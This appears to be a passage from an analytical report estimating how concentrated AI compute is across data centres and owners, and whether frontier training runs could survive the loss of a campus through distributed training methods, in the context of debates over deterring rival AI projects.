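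Outsiders may have trouble telling the purposes apart, because there are also ordinary reasons to protect data centres that don't depend on a belief in superintelligence. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls "continuity of compute" a national security priority because government functions increasingly rely on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that witnesses urged a House subcommittee to do more against attacks on data centres, and that some former officials and industry figures suggested security closer to that of nuclear plants. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* expects the new megacampuses to become high-value targets that could change defence planning.

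A rival that did believe in it might still see the hardening as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. On that reasoning, the danger would be greatest during construction, when the rival could still reach the sites but expected to lose that ability soon.

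## How concentrated AI compute is now

AI compute in the United States looks less concentrated than in the invented country, where the ten largest of 300 AI sites held 40% of the compute. The five largest American sites probably hold about 15% of the country's AI compute, though the evidence allows anything from 11% to 29%. Outside researchers can estimate the capacity of the largest sites fairly well, so most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller sites, which nobody has fully counted.

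### The five largest sites

In late November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. The largest, Colossus 2, had 1,246 megawatts, and the next four had 1,037, 824, 676 and 636. Together, these five had 4,419 megawatts, or 28% of the total. The other 94 averaged 120 megawatts.

That is a share of a catalogue, and the catalogue leaves out much of the world. In early November Epoch AI estimated that it covered 45% of the AI compute in operation, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. (Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure lies in that range.) The five sites' share of world compute then depends on the coverage:

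- At 45% coverage: 0.28 × 0.45 ≈ 13%.
- At 30% coverage: 0.28 × 0.30 ≈ 8%.
- At 78% coverage: 0.28 × 0.78 ≈ 22%.

These calculations use share of power in place of share of compute, but the resulting error is probably small compared with the width of the interval.

Comparing H100e directly avoids the question of coverage. The same five sites have about 4.85 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if chips take three months to install. That total is eleven months older than the site figures. Epoch AI's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) estimates that the world's stock grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If that trend continued through 2026, about 48 million H100e were running in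 late November (16 million × 3.3^(11/12)). The five sites would hold 10% of that, or between 8% and 12% across the growth interval.

According to Epoch AI's dated estimates for individual sites, the five largest had about 1.65 million H100e between them at the end of 2025, or about 10% of the running total.

The gap between 13% and 10% has two possible explanations. One is that the five sites did have 13% of the world's compute in November. In that case the world had only about 38 million H100e, and the stock had grown by about 2.6 times a year, slightly below the interval. The other is that the catalogue covers about 36% of the world's compute, which is well inside Epoch AI's range. The second seems more likely, but the world total is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that suppliers have delivered, whether or not they have been switched on, and does not subtract retired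 chips. Most of its intervals span a factor of about two.

All five sites are in the United States. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, but their dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. If the 75% share still holds, the five sites have between 13% and 17% of American compute. Using the ends of the coverage interval widens that range to between 11% and 29%.

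### The largest site and the whole stock

AI compute becomes more concentrated if the biggest sites grow faster than the world's total stock. So far the two seem to be growing at about the same rate. The record for the most compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The world's stock also doubles about every seven months, with an interval of six to eight months.

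| Date | Largest site (H100e) | Sold worldwide (H100e) | Largest site's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 100,000 | 6.7 million | 1.5% |
| End of 2025 | 470,000 | 20 million | 2.4% |
| Late November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 60 million (projected) | 2.5% |

The world figure for 2024 follows from Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled during 2025. The figure for 2026 extends the 3.3-fold trend.

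The rise between the first two rows is mostly due to the dates they use. In February 2025, seven weeks after the first row, the Colossus 1 site grew from 100,000 H100e to 200,000, which raised its share to about 2.6%. The record jumps whenever a large building opens, while chip sales add to the stock continuously. With only two years of data, it is hard to tell a slow rise in concentration from these jumps.

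The largest site's electrical power has grown more slowly than its compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, against 3.3 times for compute. Chips that do more calculation per watt account for the remaining factor of about 1.4 a year.

The largest site's share of the world's AI computing power may fall over the next year. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. In mid-2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest site would reach 2 million H100e in October 2027 and 3.7 million at the start of 2028. If the world's stock of AI chips kept tripling every year until then, the largest site's share would drop to about 1.2% and then recover to 1.7%. But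 construction schedules slip, and continued tripling is a strong assumption.

### Regions, owners and users

Sites can also cluster within a region. Of the 99 sites Epoch AI covers, 37 are in five states: 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. These counts do not reflect the sites' size, and Epoch AI treats neighbouring buildings with different owners as separate data centres. Its researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park as a Meta campus they were studying. A regional power failure or storm could therefore interrupt more compute than the figures for single sites suggest.

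Ownership is far more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first, with the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total. An article on longform.social gives Epoch AI's estimates for the others: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, about 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle.

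Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, but that compute is spread across many sites, and none of the five largest sites belongs to Google. At the end of May 2026, Epoch AI listed 13 operating Google sites with about 1.6 million H100e in total, the largest of which had 310,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track where the chips are, and reports that American cloud companies often build abroad.

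Ownership matters more for reallocation. A government that wanted to move surviving chips to one lab would have to deal with a handful of companies, because it owns little AI compute itself. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%.

Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the compute then running. OpenAI, the largest user, had about 11%. Much of the compute these labs did not use went to selecting advertisements and posts, running other AI products, or serving the ordinary customers of cloud companies. The labs' share may have grown since then, because OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

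A lab can depend heavily on one campus even when that campus holds a small part of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one Amazon campus, which Amazon is widely reported to have built for Anthropic, held the equivalent of about 470,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's total compute was 1.19 million H100 equivalents, so the campus supplied about 39% of it. Epoch AI's interval for that total puts the share between 27% and 56%. The same campus held about 3% of the AI compute running worldwide.

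Other labs depended less on a single campus. The largest campus OpenAI used at that time had 370,000 H100e, shared with Microsoft, and supplied at most 21% of OpenAI's compute. Google's largest site in Epoch AI's list had 210,000 H100e, at most 13% of what Google DeepMind used. Anthropic has since rented capacity from SpaceX and CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, which should make it less dependent on any one site. However, the Amazon campus has also grown, to 818,000 H100e.

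The figures for users are the least reliable because cloud companies and labs often keep secret who rents which building. Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know who uses a site or how much of it they use.

### China's smaller stock

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and their share had been falling. That is about 1 million of the world's 20 million H100e, or about as much as Oracle alone owned. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites research by Grunewald and Fist, who estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Even several times that number would not bring China close to the American total.

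Pilz and colleagues gave China a higher share, 15% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, but they counted by location and used a partial dataset. Measuring electrical power would also make China's share look larger, because its own chips do less computing per watt. Huawei, the country's main chip designer, has a site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100e, or about 2,100 watts per H100e, compared with 845 at Colossus 2.

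Huawei's Horinger site has grown slowly, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. Two more buildings had brought the total to 81,000 by August 2026, and Epoch AI projects 141,000 for early 2028. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7% as much compute as Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate for Colossus 2, which lowers the figure to about 5.5%.

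China has a larger known site than Horinger, an Alibaba campus that Epoch AI estimates had about 130,000 H100e by January 2026. That is small by American standards, but it was about 13% of the compute that Chinese companies owned. The largest American site at the time held about 3% of American compute, assuming three-quarters of the world's stock was in the United States. China's AI compute may therefore be more concentrated than America's, measured by the share of the national stock at a single site. The comparison is rough because counting smuggled chips would lower the Chinese percentage, and Epoch AI has no complete count of sites in either country.

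Government planning may also concentrate Chinese compute by region. In 2022 Beijing launched the Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, which steers new data centres into ten clusters, many of them in inland provinces with cheap electricity. Horinger is one of the clusters, and the Alibaba campus is in another. But a cluster is a much looser grouping than a campus and can contain many sites with different owners.

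Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad, which ownership figures don't count. Nobody has published a good total. One site in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100e in January 2026, more than three times what Horinger has now. Epoch AI does not list the site's users, but if a Chinese company rented all of it, the compute available to China would rise by more than a quarter. The US government might be able to end such a lease by regulation, without sabotage.

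The gap between the American and Chinese stocks of AI compute will probably stay wide if China relies on its own chips. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100 chips and Huawei 132,000, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Epoch AI expects a shortage of advanced memory to hold Huawei back. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produces in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

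American export policy could change this faster than Chinese factories could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers what would happen if the United States allowed the sale of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 in Epoch AI's measure, so the sale would roughly quadruple the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The Council warns that China could then build some of the largest AI data centres in the world. These might be China's first sites on the American scale.

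Outsiders know much less about China's sites than about America's. American researchers rely on building permits, which many local governments publish, but China often has no equivalent online. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless sellers have to verify who their customers are.

### What the uncatalogued half implies

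The 99 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue together hold about 45% of the world's AI compute, so closing all of them would leave more than half of it running. Even if they held 78%, the upper end of the interval for that estimate, the remaining 22% would be more than four times the share that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how many sites make up a given share of American compute. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's stock, a quarter of American compute is about 19% of the world's, which equals 42% of the power in the catalogue, or 6.5 gigawatts. The five largest sites supply 4.4 gigawatts. The remaining 2.1 would take at least four more sites if each were as large as the fifth, or about 18 of average size. So a quarter of American compute is in roughly nine to 23 sites. Half of it would need five-sixths of the catalogue's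 power, and so most of its sites.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues, who are critics of MAIM, thought a rival would have to hit hundreds of targets. They were roughly right if the goal is to disable about half of American compute, since hitting all 99 sites in the catalogue might not be enough. But Hendrycks and Khoja's argument doesn't require disabling that much, because it is about frontier projects, and a frontier lab can have two-fifths of its compute on one campus.

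Epoch AI says that many smaller uncatalogued data centres, under 100 megawatts each, could add up to a significant amount of compute. With chips as efficient as those at the five largest sites, a 100-megawatt site would have about 110,000 H100e, more than the 100,000 at the world's largest AI site in September 2024. Some large American sites are also hard to measure, because Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

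Other parts of the compute missing from Epoch AI's data would be less useful to a lab that had lost its main campus. The data mostly covers sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the missing compute includes older chips in older buildings. Chips in other countries are also more likely to be missing, and an American lab might not be able to rent them in a crisis. Some of the remaining chips already run advertising systems that their owners would be reluctant to switch off. A lab could therefore use less than the missing 55% of the world's compute, but nobody has estimated how much less.

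## Whether one training run can be spread across many sites

A lab that loses its main campus can use the country's other chips for a big training run only if chips at many sites can train one model. This is possible within limits. Two sites a thousand kilometres apart have trained one model at nearly full speed over dedicated fibre. Sites with ordinary links can do it by exchanging updates less often, though this probably makes the model somewhat worse. But the published tests are far smaller than frontier runs, and spreading a run across sites protects it only if training continues when one site stops.

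### Averaging updates at every step

The simplest way to divide a run between sites is data parallelism, in which every site holds a complete copy of the model. A step works much as it does among the chips on one campus, but between whole sites:

1. The lab divides the step's training text, called a batch, among the sites in proportion to their computing power.
2. Each site runs its share through its copy of the model and calculates a gradient, the list of changes to the parameters that its text calls for.
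3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them, giving more weight to sites that processed more text.
4. Every site applies the same averaged change, so all the copies are identical again when the next step begins.

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If site *i* processes *n*ᵢ of the batch's *N* tokens and calculates the gradient *g*ᵢ, the average is the sum over all sites of (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × *g*ᵢ. One site processing the whole batch would get the same average, so in principle splitting the batch across sites does not make the model worse. Labs usually split the model itself only among chips inside one site.

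Data parallelism requires sites to exchange a large amount of data once per training step. For example, a model with a trillion parameters might be trained at a ring of sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, with 16 bits for each value in the gradient. Each site passes partial sums to its two neighbours until every site has the full average, so each link carries about one full gradient's worth of data in each direction.

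- Traffic per step: 10¹² parameters × 16 bits = 16 terabits, or 2 terabytes.
- Signal delay: light needs about 5 microseconds to cover a kilometre of fibre, so 4,800 km × 5 µs = 24 milliseconds.
- Link speed: if a step takes five seconds and the exchange may take a twentieth of that, 226 milliseconds remain for sending 16 terabits, which needs about 71 terabits per second.

One pair of fibres with standard equipment carries about 51 terabits per second, so two pairs would be enough. Distance matters little in this example, because the signal delay is half a percent of the step. Most of the exchange time is spent sending the data into the fibre, and a company can shorten that by buying more fibre.

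### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI did the same calculation for a training run far larger than any yet attempted. Its design uses 10 gigawatts, nearly six times what all of Colossus 2 probably draws, across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power station with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect them. With about 3.7 million chips, the network could perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, a hundred times the total for Grok 4. Epoch AI assumed that all of this computation would go into pre-training a model with 72 trillion parameters, because pre-training is the hardest kind of work to spread across sites.

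Each exchange would move about 1.15 petabits along every link. Epoch AI chose links of 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Sending the data would take about 190 milliseconds, and signal delay would bring the total to roughly 220 milliseconds. That is under 5% of a five-second step, so the run would finish at most five days later than on a single campus. The run would probably lose less time than that, since sites can start sending one part of the gradient while they are still calculating the rest.

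The network would add less than 0.2% to the cost of the data centres and chips. Epoch AI put the fibre and its installation at about $290 million and the switches at $120 million. Building the data centres would cost around $90 billion and the racks of chips about $150 billion.

The design depends heavily on the length of each step, and so on the size of the batch. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond some size the extra text adds very little. Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments to put this limit at 1.1 billion tokens for its imagined run. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model with published training methods, used batches of at most 63 million. With batches of that size, the same 2,000 trillion tokens would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and a 220-millisecond exchange would nearly double the length of the run unless the sites could overlap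 it with their calculations. Nobody would train such a large model with such small batches, but the comparison gives a sense of how much the small estimated delay from distance depends on an extrapolation.

Spreading out also makes the work harder to organise. The lab would have to coordinate checkpoints and scheduling across 23 sites, and the builder would need permits in many states, as well as skilled labour and materials at each site.

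Epoch AI expects companies to build single campuses of up to about a gigawatt and to spread out mainly when they want more than 10 gigawatts. Utilities often prefer several moderate customers to one very large one, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Even if a company spread its computing across sites only to get enough electricity, a rival would find the project harder to delay.

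### What companies have done

The clearest public test used only 3,072 chips. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on them in one data centre, then on the same number split equally between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart. Training across two sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed. At that rate, a run that takes 100 days on one site would take about 104 days on two.

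NVIDIA reduced the long-distance traffic by averaging gradients in three stages. Chips within each data centre first combined their gradients, the two data centres then exchanged the combined results, and each distributed the overall average among its own chips. The software also split the exchange into pieces and sent them while the chips were calculating. NVIDIA reported speed but not the quality of the resulting model. However, there is little reason to expect a worse model, because the two sites still averaged at every step.

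The test also gives a rough check on Epoch AI's figure for signal delay. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the sites and back, about twice what the distance alone would suggest, probably because cables do not run straight and equipment adds delay. If the 4,800-kilometre ring were as slow for its length, its delay would rise from 24 milliseconds to about 50, and the exchange would take about 240 milliseconds, still within Epoch AI's limit of 250.

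According to Epoch AI, Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 between several data centre buildings near each other. Epoch AI guesses there were two to four, possibly all on one campus. This is good evidence that the method works on a leading model, but weaker evidence that a lab could keep training after losing a campus.

Microsoft makes the largest claim, that its linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta can work on one job. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts them roughly 700 miles apart, slightly farther than the two in NVIDIA's test. In *Infinite scale*, Microsoft says it added over 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year. It names no model that the two sites have trained together, so the announcement shows only that Microsoft has built the connection and intends to use it.

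Other companies can now buy similar equipment. CRN's *Nvidia* reports that CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, was among the first customers for a networking product that joins distant data centres and adjusts to the distance between them. If such links become common, more labs will be able to run one job across two or three campuses, but they will still have to install the links and learn to use them in advance.

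### Exchanging updates less often

Sites without dedicated fibre can reduce the traffic between them by averaging less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site starts from the same copy of the model and trains alone for *H* steps on its own data. It then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to get its total change over those steps. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared copy, and they all start the next round from that copy.

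Traffic falls by a factor of *H*. If sites in the trillion-parameter example exchanged data once every 100 steps, they would exchange 16 terabits every 500 seconds. Spreading the transfer over the whole interval would require 32 gigabits per second on each link, or 8 if they rounded every value to four bits. Companies can already get such speeds between data centres without laying new cable.

The copies drift apart while they train alone, and averaging them gives a somewhat worse model than training a single model on all the data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's inventors went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small reduction in performance. The number of copies matters more. Epoch AI estimates from later experiments that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor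 of 1.5. Extending that trend gives a factor of about 1.6 for ten copies and 1.8 for 23.

Google's newer results look better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters scored about the same on standard benchmarks whether they were trained with eight copies or with ordinary data parallelism. With 16 copies the scores were slightly worse.

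These two findings may not conflict. In the same experiments, giving a 2-billion-parameter model five times as much text raised its average score on the text benchmarks by 2.7 points. At that rate, 1.5 times as much compute would add about 0.7 of a point. The differences between the two methods ranged from 0.7 of a point in favour of data parallelism to 0.4 in favour of the new one. Differences this small could hide a penalty of the size Epoch AI describes, so the benchmark scores are not enough to tell whether there is one.

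Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a 1.5-fold penalty would equal only about three months' growth.

In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) describes how Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips across four regions of the United States, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran at around the same speed as it did with all the chips in one place. Douillard says it was more than 20 times faster than data parallelism across the same regions, but Douillard, Rush and colleagues call that comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large data-parallel run would reserve far more bandwidth. According to Miller (2026), in *Google Explores Distributed AI Training*, the work is still research and is meant to use idle computing capacity across Google's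 data centres.

Several groups are working on the step in DiLoCo where every copy has to wait for the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 paper from a leading machine-learning conference, calls this exchange "brittle to stragglers and transient failures", meaning that one slow or missing participant can hold everyone up. It replaces the exact average with an approximate one, which participants build up by mixing their results with each other, and tests this on models of up to a billion parameters. In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) use a similar scheme in which each participant sends only a small part of its parameters to a few peers. They report that training kept its speed when links temporarily slowed.

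### Training over the public internet

The most extreme form of dispersal would use thousands of small computers on ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI calculates that participants with home connections would need about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 if they exchanged full gradients at every step. All practical projects therefore exchange data less often, send fewer or less precise numbers, or both.

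The most ambitious finished example is the training of a model with 72 billion parameters, which *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes as the largest pre-training run of its kind in both compute and model size. Participants, each with at least eight powerful Nvidia chips, trained alone for 30 steps at a time and then sent only the most important changes, in a form over 146 times smaller than the full gradient. They could join and leave freely, and the organisers kept slightly more of them active than a round needed so that others could quickly replace those who dropped out.

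The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the finished model scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models differ in their training data and recipes, so the comparison is not fully controlled. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. The result is good evidence that the method works at 72 billion parameters, but frontier models can have trillions.

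Participants can also divide the model. In *Agora* (2026), the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model over the internet with different participants holding different layers, so nobody needed a machine big enough for the whole model. They had to compress the partial results that passed between layers to avoid overwhelming the connections. This approach suits larger models better because making a model wider increases the computation faster than the traffic.

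In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. Covenant-72B, which was still training at the time, used an estimated 5 × 10²³ operations in total, also about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. This estimate assumes six operations per parameter per token, the rule that gives Epoch AI's figure for an earlier internet-trained model.

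The computing power used to train models over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates held, internet training would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the projects can find enough chips. Based on comparisons with the Bitcoin network and the largest volunteer computing project, which did protein research, it estimated that the training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. It does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

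A leading lab has little reason to train over the internet, because it can afford better-connected sites. Internet training matters more for monitoring, since many proposals for regulating AI assume that frontier models need large, visible data centres. Epoch AI thinks governments could still keep track of several large data centres on a dedicated fibre network. A state watching a rival would have more sites to monitor, but the sites in a 23-site network would still be far larger than the ordinary cloud buildings that a lab might hide among.

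### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

In reinforcement learning, the copies of the model don't need to exchange anything while they attempt their tasks. Each copy sends back its attempts for a program to score, and even a very long attempt is a small text file.

More data travels in the other direction, because every site needs the new version of the model after an update. A trillion-parameter model takes up 16 terabits at 16 bits per parameter, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can deliver in 160 seconds. The copies can keep working with an old version in the meantime, and Epoch AI notes that labs often let them run two to five updates behind, which avoids much of the wait.

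Generating attempts also takes more chip time than learning from them. In INTELLECT-2, a run by the company Prime Intellect, over 800 participants helped train a 32-billion-parameter model over the internet. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as the machines updating the model, partly because the company discarded groups of attempts the model could not learn from. So about 80% of the run's compute could be almost anywhere, but the machines providing the other 20% had to exchange gradients in the usual way.

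A frontier lab could not necessarily split its work the same way. Each copy of a very large model still needs a rack or more of tightly connected chips, so the work could be spread across many medium-sized data centres but not scattered single machines. Prime Intellect trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place. Still, a lab that lost a campus during reinforcement learning would probably find it easier to continue elsewhere than one that lost a campus during pre-training. This advantage grows as running copies of the model makes up more of the work, although Epoch AI warns that a new training method could favour single campuses again.

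### Whether spreading a run protects it

Dispersal can make a run less reliable. Suppose each site works 99% of the time, failures at different sites are unrelated, and every site has to take part in every step. Ten sites would then all be working only 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time, so a run that needs 100 days of computing would take about 111 days, compared with 101 on a single campus. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would all be working 0.99²³ ≈ 79% of the time, and the run would take about 126 days.

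This assumes that the lab waits for the missing site each time, but it doesn't have to. Under data parallelism every site holds the whole model, so the other sites can divide the missing site's share of the text among themselves and continue. If the lab can do this quickly, ten sites that each work 99% of the time give it about 99% of their combined compute, the same share as a single campus with that uptime. For 99.6% of the time, at least nine of the ten sites are working at the same time.

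Dispersal is most useful when a site is permanently lost. If a 100-day run spread across *n* sites of equal size loses one of them on day 60, the remaining 40 days of work take 40 × *n*/(*n* − 1) days.

- Two sites: 80 days, a delay of 40.
- Ten sites: about 44 days, a delay of a little over four.
- Twenty-three sites: about 42 days, a delay of less than two.

If a campus went offline, a run that used only that campus would stop until the lab found other chips. A run split across two linked campuses would continue, but it would be badly delayed unless the lab could add chips from elsewhere. Two is the most campuses that NVIDIA and Microsoft have publicly described linking over a long distance for a single run.

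How quickly a run can drop a failed part and carry on is something Douillard, Rush and colleagues studied directly. They gave each group of chips its own copy of the model and let it train without waiting for the others. A separate program collects updates from whichever groups are available, counts a missing group as zero, and sends out the result. A group that returns after a long absence copies the current model from a healthy one. In simulations where each chip failed once a year on average, they measured what share of the machine's time went into useful training:

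| Simulated chips | Lock-step, unable to drop failed parts | Lock-step, able to drop them | Eight independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Douillard compares the 88% for eight groups with the 27%. Comparing it with the 58% is fairer, because Google can already drop failed groups of chips in an ordinary lock-step run. The independent groups still did much better, and their advantage grew with the number of chips.

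The simulation models chips that fail at random and later recover. At 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds, so the time spent rearranging the run greatly slows training. The loss of a whole site is far rarer, and a lab could spend several hours rearranging a lock-step run after one without much effect on the finishing date. Google's approach also worked in a test closer to the loss of a site. Douillard reports that training continued when the team removed entire groups of chips, and that the groups later rejoined.

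The assumption that sites fail independently is the weakest part of these calculations. Sites in one run share software, staff and a network, and often a power grid. Cloud regions that were supposed to be separate have failed together. A faulty update or a cyberattack that reached every site would stop a dispersed run just as it would stop a run on one campus. Tampering at one site could also spread to the others, because averaging puts each site's changes into every other site's copy of the model. Dispersal protects better against physical damage, though the lab then has more buildings to guard.

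A lab can get some of the same benefit without spreading a run, by storing checkpoints elsewhere and moving the whole job to another large site if it has one. Spreading the run helps most when no surviving site is large enough to hold it alone. A lab that had already linked its sites with fast fibre could lose one and continue within hours or days. A lab without such links would have to fall back on the methods that exchange updates rarely. It might then need about 50% more compute for the same result, and it would be using those methods on a model many times larger than the largest published example, which has 72 billion parameters.

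## How much computing power a leading lab needs to stay at the frontier

Even a lab that could train across many sites would need enough chips after losing a campus. At the end of 2025, the five leading American labs each used between about 5% and 15% of the country's AI compute, so the country could lose well over half of its AI chips and still have enough to match any one lab's previous supply. Whether the lab could keep up its research would depend on how much of the remaining compute it could get and use and, if that was less than before, on how much the shortage slowed its work.

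### The labs' shares of American compute

Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that more than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and that the share is growing. Three-quarters of the 16 million H100e running worldwide at the end of 2025 is 12 million, and dividing Epoch AI's estimates for each lab by that total gives these shares:

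| Lab | Compute used (H100e) | Share of US compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 15% | 10–18% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 13% | 8–21% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 10% | 7–14% |
| Meta's AI lab | 1.00 million | 8% | 5–14% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 5% | 5–6% |

The ranges cover only the uncertainty about each lab's computing power, but the American total is uncertain too. If chips take six months to install instead of three, only about 9 million H100e were running in the United States, and OpenAI's share rises to 19%. Any chips the labs rent abroad would lower their shares.

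The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how they divide their chips between their AI labs and everything else. Google had about 4 million H100e running, according to Epoch AI, and says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. On the median estimate, DeepMind was not using about 2.4 million of Google's H100e. Google could have used these to replace all of DeepMind's compute, but only by taking chips from paying customers and from the systems that choose its advertisements.

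The shares of OpenAI and Anthropic have probably risen since. Epoch AI expected each company's compute to roughly quadruple during 2026 while the world's stock roughly tripled, which would put OpenAI at about 19% of American compute and Anthropic at about 13%. Later spending figures fit this forecast for Anthropic. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but puts OpenAI's growth at only threefold a year. A fifth of American compute is therefore a reasonable round figure for the largest lab now.

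The leading labs' share of the world's compute may rise quickly. Epoch AI worked through a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and their combined share grows by about a third each year. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five.

### Where the compute goes inside a lab

A lab that loses chips can choose which work to stop, so how it divides its compute matters as much as the total. The best-documented case is still OpenAI in 2024, when final training runs accounted for about a tenth of its spending on research and development compute.

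Epoch AI's $5 billion figure for that spending depends on a guess about how OpenAI accounts for research compute. OpenAI's accounts reportedly listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the cost of the research compute spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs about 8%.

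MiniMax and Z.ai show a similar pattern on far smaller budgets of $141 million and $216 million a year, respectively. MiniMax's share is higher largely because of one video model, which probably accounted for about 40% of its final-run compute. Denain and Wu calculate that without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, close to Z.ai's, though they treat this figure as a lower bound.

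A final training run can tie up a large share of a lab's compute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training began around May 2024 and ended in September. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024, so it probably had around 200,000 in the middle of the year. The run's 40,000 to 100,000 H100s would have been between a fifth and a half of that. Losing the site during a final run could therefore force a lab to stop a lot of other work to replace the lost compute.

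A lab can sometimes stay at the frontier without a bigger final training run. OpenAI had multiplied training compute by roughly 100 with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

Experiments may take a growing share of a leading lab's compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, by the AI Futures Project, projects how such a lab would divide its compute in 2027, once AI systems do much of the research: 35% for experiments, 20% for synthetic data, about 20% each for training runs and outside customers, and only 5–10% for running the AI researchers themselves. The forecast was made for a scenario, so it is much weaker evidence than a company's accounts, but it points the same way as OpenAI's figures.

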